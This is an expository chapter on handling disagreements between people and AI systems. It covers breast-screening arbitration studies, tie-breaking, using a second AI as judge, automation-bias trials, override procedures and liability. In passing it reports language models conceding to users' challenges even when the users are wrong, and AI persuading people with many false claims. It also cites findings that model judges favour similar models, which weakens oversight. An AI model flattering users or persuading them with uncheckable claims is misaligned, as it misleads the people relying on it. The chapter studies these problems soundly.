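The tie-breakers chose the AI's answer more often than people who saw its advice did, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who saw its advice adopted it in 34% of cases, while the tie-breakers chose the AI's answer in 71%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases, while the tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer in 47%. Tie-breaking did better overall because the AI was right more often than not.

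In 100 typical disagreements from these datasets, the AI would be right in about 62. Tie-breakers would settle 44 of those correctly and 18 of the other 38, for a total of 62. People with advice would get 21 of the 62 and 30 of the 38 right, or about 51 in total. An organisation that followed the AI in every disagreement would also be right in 62. On these averages, the tie-breakers made up for the first person's reluctance to take good advice but did no better than the AI. They caught fewer than half of the AI's errors, evidently because the cases it got wrong were hard for them too.

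The averages combine very different tasks, and tie-breaking can do better than the AI where people are good at the task. If errors are independent, people have to be right more than 81% of the time for tie-breaking to improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, and more than 72% of the time if the AI is right 87% of the time.

Berger and colleagues also compared tie-breaking with showing people the AI's advice along with an explanation or other supporting information. Tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three were all tests of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker with 51% accuracy is little better than a coin toss, and settling disagreements by coin toss gives an accuracy halfway between those of the two original judges, in this case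 69%. People who see the AI's answer can do better than that without being good at the task, as long as they accept the answer often enough.

The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters a lot. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, when someone from the strongest third of people broke the tie, the weakest third gained 17 percentage points over AI advice, and even the strongest third gained 5.6. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. An organisation with a few excellent specialists should use them to settle disagreements and let less experienced staff make the first judgement. The specialists may still be busy, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker.

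### Arbitration in breast screening

British breast screening already works much like this. Two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and other readers arbitrate if the first two disagree. Some centres also send every recall to arbitration.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an AI replaces the second reader. The researchers ran a Google AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs, following each centre's usual rules, to arbitrate the cases that needed it. They could see the areas the AI had marked. The results didn't affect any patient's care, but the readers actually arbitrated the cases, whereas most earlier studies had simulated arbitration.

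The researchers had the women's records for the next 39 months, so they knew who was later diagnosed with cancer. Some of these cancers caused symptoms before the next screening, three years later, and others were found at that screening. An AI that flags them on the earlier mammogram might allow earlier treatment. In the table, the figures before arbitration count a woman as flagged if either of the first two judges wanted to recall her.

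| | Two human readers, before arbitration | After | Human and AI, before arbitration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer not recalled (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

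Before arbitration, the human and the AI together flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two human readers did. Arbitration removed most of that advantage and most of the false alarms, and the final results with the AI were no worse overall than those with two human readers.

Distrust of the AI explains only part of this, because the arbiters also dismissed most of the early warnings when both readers were human. They dismissed 13 of the 21 flagged cancers that appeared between screenings and 17 of the 30 that appeared at the next one. With the AI, they dismissed larger shares, 32 of 44 and 61 of 80.

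Warren and colleagues reviewed the cases of 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged but the arbiters had decided not to recall. Only 13 of these cancers had been found at that screening in ordinary care. For 84 of the women, the researchers could compare the AI's marks with the true position of the cancer.

- In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also other areas.
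- In four, who had more than one cancer, it had marked one of them and missed another.
- In 36, it had marked the wrong place.

The arbiters' decisions were defensible given what they could see. They overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer. Of all the women the AI wanted to recall but the arbiters did not, about one in 26 had a cancer or later developed one, compared with about one in five of the women the arbiters did recall. Unless the arbiters could tell the two groups apart, they would have had to recall the other 2,307 women to catch all 93 cancers. When the AI had marked the wrong place, an arbiter who saw nothing suspicious there was correct about that spot, and more tests on it might not have found the cancer.

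For three-quarters of the 93 women, the arbiters also had earlier mammograms, which this AI does not use. Readers often said that these earlier images had affected their decision. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, but in these women that reasoning may have led the arbiters to dismiss a slow-growing cancer.

The 24 women with only a correct mark are the most troubling cases, but even these don't show that the arbiters were careless. Human arbiters will usually confirm only what they can see for themselves. If an AI is useful because it picks up signs that people miss, people will tend to overrule it in the cases where it is most useful. This is Bainbridge's problem again, and choosing more careful arbiters won't remove it. Warren and colleagues suggest other ways to use such warnings, including following up some women earlier or sending those the AI is most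 confident about straight to further tests. These would let the hospital act on a warning that nobody can confirm by eye.

Arbiters may also treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. After accounting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI, mainly because the radiologists were more willing to reject the AI's false alarms than a colleague's. They also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI. Final decisions were still less accurate with the AI (81%) than with another radiologist (85%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

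In this experiment, radiologists corrected fewer errors when the source of each opinion was hidden. They corrected 19% of first readers' errors when they knew whether a person or the AI had made them, and 14% when they didn't. A judge who knows what kinds of mistake an AI tends to make can look for them. The study had only 220 women, 85 of them with cancer, so readers may behave differently in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

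### Adding the AI instead of replacing a reader

A Scottish study called GEMINI used the AI as an extra check. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), 10,889 women had the usual two human readers, with arbitration if the two disagreed, and none of these readers saw the AI's result. If the readers decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her, two or three senior readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 women this way and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised the total by about 10%. Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the readers had decided against recall.

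In this design the AI could add recalls but couldn't cause anybody to miss a cancer that the human readers had found. The senior readers also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes, not only clearly suspicious ones. That may have made them more willing than the London arbiters to act on a faint sign.

GEMINI can't show how many cancers the senior readers dismissed, because three years of follow-up were not yet available. If cancer was as common among the 1,290 women they did not recall as among the women the London arbiters declined to recall against the AI's advice, the senior readers would have dismissed about 50 cases. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different AI systems and thresholds. But the 11 cancers show only what the review gained, and if the London study had stopped at the same point, it would have missed most of the 93.

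The two designs also affect workload differently. The extra reviews in GEMINI added 6% to the human workload, and 63% of them took no more than 30 seconds. In London, replacing the second reader halved the number of first and second readings for the women whose images the AI could process, but arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283 (53%). At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations more than doubled.

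A centre can still save time overall. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated the effect for the same AI at five screening services. Arbitrations rose by 60%, but total reading time fell by 32%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. At some centres the staff who do ordinary readings don't arbitrate, so the senior readers who do could end up with more work while their colleagues have less.

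Kelly and colleagues also calculated that replacing the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% before arbitration. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate, they found no significant difference in detection. An organisation that tests an AI should therefore include the third judge in the test, or it may count benefits that the judge will remove.

### A second AI as the judge

Another AI is cheaper than a second doctor and can answer immediately. Suppose a second AI, also right 95% of the time, settles disagreements between the radiologist and the first AI. If all three make independent errors, the final decision is right 98.3% of the time, which is better than with a second radiologist. If the second AI always makes the same errors as the first, it always sides with the first and accuracy stays at 95%.

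The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the second AI is wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, accuracy is 96.8%, slightly better than with an independent second radiologist. But the second AI would then side with the first in half of the disagreements where the radiologist was right, making those mistakes by the first AI look as though somebody had checked them.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models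 acting as judges tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves. Buying the second AI from another company helps, but doesn't guarantee independence.

A hospital can measure shared errors on past cases with known outcomes, but that won't reveal the hidden failures described earlier. Two classifiers trained on images from the same hospital might both have learned to recognise its portable scanner. A second system that uses different evidence, such as blood tests instead of images, is safer.

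In an early design, *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman and colleagues paired an AI with another that had learned the same task separately, and called in a human to decide only when the two disagreed. On a standard test of image recognition, this reduced the error rate from 8.0% to 2.8%. They also compared Tesla's Autopilot with a separate neural network that steered from camera images. Disagreements between the two predicted about 90% of the difficult situations in which Autopilot had stopped steering and the driver had taken over. People can use this method without knowing how either system works, so it suits opaque AI. But it gives no warning when both systems make the same mistake.

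AI can also help a human judge who knows less than the systems in dispute. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people also judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The benefit was smaller for people whose existing beliefs conflicted with the evidence.

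These results are encouraging for disputes that depend on a document. In the story experiment, the debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A debate about a benefit claim could work the same way, with each side pointing to entries in the file. Debate is less promising for a mammogram. An image classifier can't argue for its answer, and a language model defending that answer would have to guess how the classifier reached it. The judge might be persuaded by a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with why the classifier flagged the image.

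### Which disagreements merit a third judge's time

Some disagreements don't need another expert. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, separate genuine disagreements from mistakes by the doctor and malfunctions of the machine. In one of their examples, a doctor copies a patient's treatment history incorrectly. In another, the system misreads an image and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no symptoms. Anyone can settle these cases by checking the record or running the image again. Another expert has something to judge only in the third example, where the doctor sees no cancer, the system reports an early one, and neither has made an obvious error.

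Even then, a third opinion is useful only if it could change the decision. In the lung-clot example, the hospital should treat whenever the probability of a clot is above about 9%. The table shows how the probability changes after a second radiologist gives an independent opinion.

| Share of scans with a clot | Who reports a clot | Probability of a clot | If the second radiologist reports one | If the second radiologist sees none | Is a third opinion useful? |
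|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Radiologist only | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.05% | No, don't treat either way |
| 1% | AI only | 3.3% | 16% | 0.6% | Yes |
| 50% | Radiologist only | 23% | 63% | 5% | Yes |
| 50% | AI only | 77% | 95% | 37% | No, treat either way |

When clots are rare, the hospital should ask for a third opinion only if the AI reports a clot and the radiologist doesn't, which is the kind of disagreement GEMINI's reviewers looked at. When clots are common, it should ask only if the radiologist reports a clot and the AI doesn't. Sending every disagreement to a second radiologist would waste time on the rest, and it would also make some decisions worse if the hospital treated that radiologist's opinion as final.

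The table assumes that the second radiologist's errors are independent of the others'. If the two radiologists often miss the same clots, the second one's opinion will change the probability less, and fewer disagreements will be worth sending. The hospital should then look for new evidence, such as an earlier scan or a further test, before asking for another opinion on the same image. When the senior readers in GEMINI rejected a flag, more than half the time it was because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. An AI that could use those mammograms might not have raised many of those flags.

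A wide gap between the human's answer and the AI's is not in itself a reason to ask for a third opinion. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied a related problem in the review of scientific papers. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers asked which aspects a person should also judge if there was time for only three. Under their simplest assumptions, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

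value = (effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human scores that the AI's scores do not explain).

Suppose an AI scores every paper two points too high for clarity but ranks the papers as people would. The gap is large, but subtracting two corrects it, so a human score adds nothing. If the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for the strength of its evidence, while people's scores vary widely, a human score adds a lot. Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers. With human scores for the three aspects the rule chose, they predicted reviewers' overall ratings almost as accurately as with human scores for all ten. Their predictions were substantially less accurate when they chose aspects by how much the AI and people disagreed.

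The human scores in that test came from a language model's reading of existing reviews, so the rule may work less well with people who answer the questions directly. The rule also chose between questions within a case, not between cases. But the same reasoning applies to an organisation with a queue of disagreements. If its AI regularly rates one kind of case too high, the organisation should correct for that once instead of paying a third judge to correct each rating. The judge should spend time on disagreements that nobody could have predicted, where the stakes are high and either answer could still be right.

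A third expert can't settle a disagreement about what a decision should aim at. In a case like Mary's, a second oncologist could check the AI's estimate of how well each treatment works, but the choice between treatments would still be hers.

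## Handling a disagreement while it is happening

A doctor or caseworker who disagrees with an AI usually has to act before anyone has analysed the dispute. When there are only seconds to decide, as in an airliner's cockpit, people can only follow the rule their organisation has already chosen. When there are at least a few minutes, they can take the following steps.

1. Make a decision and write it down before seeing the AI's.
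2. Check that the AI worked from the same inputs, such as the right patient, the latest scan and the correct figures.
3. Work out what the disagreement is about. It may concern a prediction, a missing fact or how much different harms matter.
4. Look for a relevant fact that the AI lacked, and find out whether it would change the AI's answer.
5. Apply the organisation's rule for disagreements. If no rule fits, choose the option that is safest to reverse and set a time to look again.
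6. Record the final decision and the reason for it before the outcome is known.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who have not made up their minds may adopt the AI's answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes clinicians who had no treatment plan of their own and took the one the AI offered.

A trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how wrong recommendations affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and checking language models, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These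 doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this automation bias, and the trial's design gives them some support. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treated a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger bias. But good advice raises scores, so there would be a gap even if every doctor had weighed the advice sensibly. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from errors harming one group and how much from good advice helping the other. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would need to show that doctors accepted a recommendation despite having evidence against it. Whether or not the effect was automation bias,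 training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not protect these doctors from its errors.

Doctors who decide before seeing an AI's answer should be less influenced by a wrong one, but a trial that compared deciding before and after had mixed results. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American doctors on the same written cases as the 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 had barely helped. The doctor and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a summary that showed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 85% if they saw the AI's assessment before giving their own and 82% if they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works. The AI alone had a mean score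 of 87% and a median of 90%, and its scores were not significantly different from those of either group of doctors who used it.

The summary may not account for all of the improvement since 2024. Only about 8% of these doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier experiment. The 75% figure also comes from the first answers of doctors who later revised them, and a second look at a case can improve an answer even without AI. The second look can't be the whole explanation, though, because the doctors who started with the AI's assessment did at least as well.

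The overall difference between the two orders was too small to distinguish from chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher. This is evidence against deciding first when the AI is the better judge, since anything that draws people towards its answers will tend to raise their scores. The same influence is harmful when the AI is wrong, as it was in half the cases given to one group of doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Deciding first therefore helps protect against the AI's errors, but may reduce accuracy when the AI is right. It also gives the organisation the record it needs to measure overrides.

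The person should keep that first decision where the AI can't read it, because an AI that repeats the decision can hide a disagreement the person needs to know about. In the trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI did not reliably ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where the AI had received them first, and in 3% of the others.

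Writing down a decision can also make people defend it. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* said they would rely on an AI if it confirmed what they already thought. But the doctors who went first in the trial were willing to change their answers. After they saw the AI's assessment, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

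### Checking what the AI was given

Some disagreements disappear once somebody corrects a faulty input, such as the zeros that replaced family histories in Allegheny County. In others, the AI received accurate but incomplete information. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, reports that panels of specialists overruled an AI because of patients' other illnesses, earlier side effects or preferences, which were missing from its input. These were legitimate reasons to depart from the AI's recommendations, even though the recommendations followed the guidelines.

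If the system can accept the missing fact, the person should add it and run the case again. A different recommendation shows that the fact mattered. The same recommendation is harder to interpret, because the AI may have given the fact little weight or ignored it. To find out which, the person can enter an extreme version of the fact in a test copy of the case. For example, if an AI still recommends blood thinners when the test copy says the patient had a major bleed yesterday, it is probably not taking bleeding into account.

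### The lung clot case, part by part

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response to a disagreement depends on its source. The doctor and the AI may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritise different values. All three differences arise in their case of a 75-year-old with a small lung clot. Dr Parker and the AI agree that the scan shows a clot, but the AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners and Dr Parker recommends monitoring.

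Dr Parker and the AI may disagree about facts, such as how likely the clot is to cause serious harm if left untreated and how likely a full dose is to cause serious bleeding. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but small ones in small arteries may not always need treatment, and the guidelines give no definite answer. Because these are predictions, a better record with similar patients is a reason to trust one party's estimates over the other's. Here neither has a better record, because Pozzi and colleagues assume the AI performs about as well as clinicians.

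**Missing information.** Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and knows the patient is worried about blood thinners after a bad experience with them. The AI may have relied mainly on the scan. Pozzi and colleagues also describe it as comparing this patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, which is strange because this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Dr Parker should therefore check whether the AI received the patient's history and used it, even if the AI has a better overall record.

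**Values.** Both recommendations are cautious, but the AI's would guard against the clot and Dr Parker's against bleeding. The AI and Dr Parker could agree on every probability and still recommend different treatments, as the invented figures in this table show. The first two columns give the number of patients harmed out of every 100. The last two add up the harm, first counting both kinds equally and then counting harm from the clot double.

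| Treatment | Serious harm from the clot | Serious bleeding | Total, counted equally | Total, clot harm counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Full dose | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Short course | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Compared with monitoring, a full dose prevents three cases of serious harm from the clot and causes five serious bleeds. A full dose is better only if harm from the clot is more than 5/3 times as bad as a bleed. No record of accurate predictions can show how to weigh the two harms, and the patient has the strongest claim to decide.

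A better record could still change the decision by correcting the probabilities. If a full dose caused serious bleeding in only four of 100 patients, the total with equal weights would be five, and a full dose would be better than monitoring under either weighting.

With the figures in the table, a short course is better than both original proposals as long as harm from the clot counts between half and four times as much as a bleed. If the patient's preferences fall in that range, nobody has to settle the dispute about values more precisely. Pozzi and colleagues suggest this compromise, but it needs its own evidence. If a short course led to three cases of serious harm from the clot and six serious bleeds, it would be the worst of the three options on either weighting.

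### Leaving a disagreement open

Pozzi and colleagues also argue that people should not always try to resolve a disagreement. It may reflect real uncertainty, and noticing this can make a doctor more careful. The doctor could repeat a test, look for more evidence, adjust a dose or refer the patient to a different specialist instead of deciding which judgment is right. They conclude that a standard protocol for every disagreement would be undesirable, because the sources of disagreement vary too much and both parties may be partly right or both wrong.

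This is good advice about what to believe, but the patient still needs a decision about treatment. Monitoring is a decision too, and the clot may grow in the meantime. Dr Parker can act without settling the question, as long as she decides what would change her mind. For example, she could start monitoring, book another scan and agree to begin treatment if the clot has grown or the patient becomes more breathless.

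Pozzi and colleagues' objection to a protocol applies strongly to a rule that always favours the same party, but less to a fixed order of checks that doesn't decide the answer in advance. They also criticise guidelines that tell clinicians to overrule an AI "when necessary" without explaining when that is, and a clinician with no protocol has the same problem. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* favours a structured procedure, with automatic referral to another person in high-stakes cases, particularly when the AI reports low confidence or high risk.

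### Asking the AI for its reasons

Asking a language model for an explanation is useful when the explanation includes something the person can check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. When a doctor objected that the case description did not mention one, the AI conceded that the recorded temperature, 99.6°F, was too low to count as a fever. The doctor could confirm this from the patient's notes. The concession alone would have been weak evidence of an error, because language models tend to agree with users who challenge them, even when the users are wrong.

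*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where readers can check an explanation against the text of the question. People corrected 27.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. They also accepted more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read the explanations did better than the AI alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

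Explanations are less helpful for predictions that nobody can check on the spot. A plausible account of why a student will pass a course may contain nothing false and still lead to the wrong prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether people's incomes were above a certain level. Written explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with an explanation (37.7%) as without one (40.0%).

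A long conversation with the AI may also persuade the human with false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

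The participants were members of the public talking to models instructed to persuade them, so a doctor discussing a scan may be harder to mislead. But knowing more about the issue protected people only modestly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among the better informed and 7.0 among the less informed.

The advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, which cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This suggests asking narrow questions instead of inviting the AI to argue its case. Dr Parker could ask which entry in the patient's record the AI used to estimate the risk of bleeding, then read that entry. A reply she can't check gives her no reason to trust the recommendation more than the AI's track record already justifies.

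Many classifiers can't answer questions. Some can highlight the part of an image that most influenced the result, which lets a doctor look for an abnormality there. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* suggests that systems should also show whether a patient differs from the people in the training data. That would help a doctor judge whether the AI's track record applies to that patient.

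A warning from outside the AI may be more useful than the AI's own explanation. In a follow-up trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark accuracy and the ratings, the trial can't show which helped. Other models may also be better at spotting planted errors than the errors they tend to make themselves.

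### Acting and recording the reason

Once the checks are complete, the person applies the organisation's rule, even if they would prefer a different one. If the rule doesn't cover the case, they need a safe default. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach or bowel problem and suggests outpatient follow-up, while the AI reports a high probability of a heart condition and advises immediate admission. The dispute is mainly factual, and heart tests could settle much of it within hours. Unless admission carries some unusual risk, the doctor should keep the patient in hospital and do the tests, because an unnecessary stay does much less harm than sending home someone with a serious heart condition.

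When a safety system has stopped something, the default should be to leave it stopped until somebody has found out why. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler roller coaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system.

The record should include the reason for following the AI as well as any reason for overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. To override the AI, the specialist has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and reassure the patient. If accepting the AI's answer requires no explanation, a busy specialist has a reason to accept it just to save time.

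A short note is often enough to explain the decision. Dr Parker might write: "AI recommends full dose. It had the scan but not the earlier bleed. Monitoring for now, repeat scan in one week." A colleague who takes over the next morning can then see what would justify changing the plan. Writing only "clinical judgement" would not help that colleague or anyone who later reviews the decision.

### Telling the person affected

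Guidance for doctors increasingly favours telling patients about AI. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians advises doctors to tell patients when AI is used in their care. Telling a patient about a disagreement goes further than disclosing that AI was used. Pozzi and colleagues argue that if Dr Parker and the AI agree about the clot but not about the treatment, she has a duty to tell the patient about the clot and may need to explain that the AI's output influenced her judgement.

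A doctor doesn't need to tell the patient about every disagreement with the AI. If the AI had the wrong scan and gave the same answer as the doctor once it had the right one, the patient usually has nothing to decide. The doctor should tell the patient about a disagreement that remains after the checks if the patient's preferences could change the decision, as they could for the 75-year-old. The patient also needs to know about the disagreement if the chosen plan depends on watching for symptoms that would mean the rejected answer was right. In both cases, the doctor should tell the patient before treatment if there is time, and soon afterwards if there isn't.

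The doctor should not ask the patient to decide whether the doctor or the AI is the better judge. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients lack the knowledge to judge between the two, but accepts that telling patients about the disagreement can help them and their doctors decide together. Dr Parker could explain that treatment would reduce the danger from the clot but increase the risk of bleeding, give the best estimates of each, and say what she recommends and why. The patient can then say which outcome they fear more.

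Patients may also want to know how good the AI is. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which a clinician's involvement made respondents 18.4% more likely to choose a medical visit, while an AI that outperformed specialists made them 32.5% more likely. A doctor who mentions the AI's record should therefore explain what it measures. Otherwise, a patient may assume that an AI that is good at predicting bleeding is also good at determining how much risk they should accept.

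Outside medicine, the person affected may know the missing fact. If a caseworker and an AI disagree about whether a claimant's income has changed, a phone call to the claimant might settle it. A public agency should normally tell people about a disputed point before deciding against them, so that they can correct the record. It may have to delay telling them if doing so would endanger somebody. For example, police who disagree with a risk score for domestic violence should not alert the suspected attacker before protecting the victim.

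## Responsibility, liability and incentives

A rule for disagreements has little effect if people expect punishment for using it. Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, followed a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong, partly because she feared discipline. People in her position consider both which decision is more likely to be right and which mistake would be worse for them.

There are four possible outcomes, and the blame falls differently in each.

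| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person followed it** | Nobody takes any blame. A person who never checked looks the same as one who did. | The person may share the blame with the organisation and the supplier, but can point to the AI's advice. |
| **The person overrode it** | The person takes most of the blame, because the record shows that the right answer was available. | The person prevented a mistake but often gets no credit, because nobody can show what would have happened. |

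In Henderson, Hart may have saved his patient from serious harm, but he can't prove it. If she had died of sepsis without the fluids, a lawyer would have asked about the alert first.

If a person is penalized *k* times as heavily for a wrong override as for wrongly following the AI, overriding lowers their expected penalty only when they think the probability that the AI is wrong is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With equal penalties, they should override whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right, which is also best for accuracy. If the penalty for a wrong override is nine times as heavy, they should follow the AI unless they are more than 90% sure it is wrong. In the earlier example of 400 overrides, 100 cited a fact the AI had not received, and 80% of those were right. Under the ninefold penalty, staff who knew those odds and wanted to protect themselves would have made none of those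 100 overrides.

Some penalty for wrong overrides may be useful, since people tend to treat too many cases as exceptions. But organisations rarely choose the size of that penalty. Managers, courts and newspapers together determine it, usually after something has gone wrong.

### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

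One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so coolant drained away. The backup supply failed because somebody had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

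Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects that the coverage left out the people who designed a control room with misleading readings, the managers who kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the regulators who overlooked valve maintenance.

The operators had overridden an automatic safety system that was working correctly, so the case doesn't support giving people more freedom to override. It also shows that an override can be wrong because of what the organisation let the person see. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often people are blamed unfairly.

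In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in a Harvard law and technology digest, notes that the car's system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin sees the driver's inattention as an example of how attention fails when people passively monitor a reliable system. This makes some lapses predictable, but choosing to watch a show is different from missing something while trying to pay attention, so the driver and the company could both be at fault.

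Htin also describes how social workers who use risk scores are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child dies, and for enforcing bias if they follow a score that turns out to be discriminatory.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives overseers a legal power to override AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision on human oversight, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to remain aware of automation bias.

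As an additional safeguard, an organisation using remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Requiring the system and both people to agree makes sense when acting on a false match is worse than missing a true one. But the two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the technology's main uses, if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

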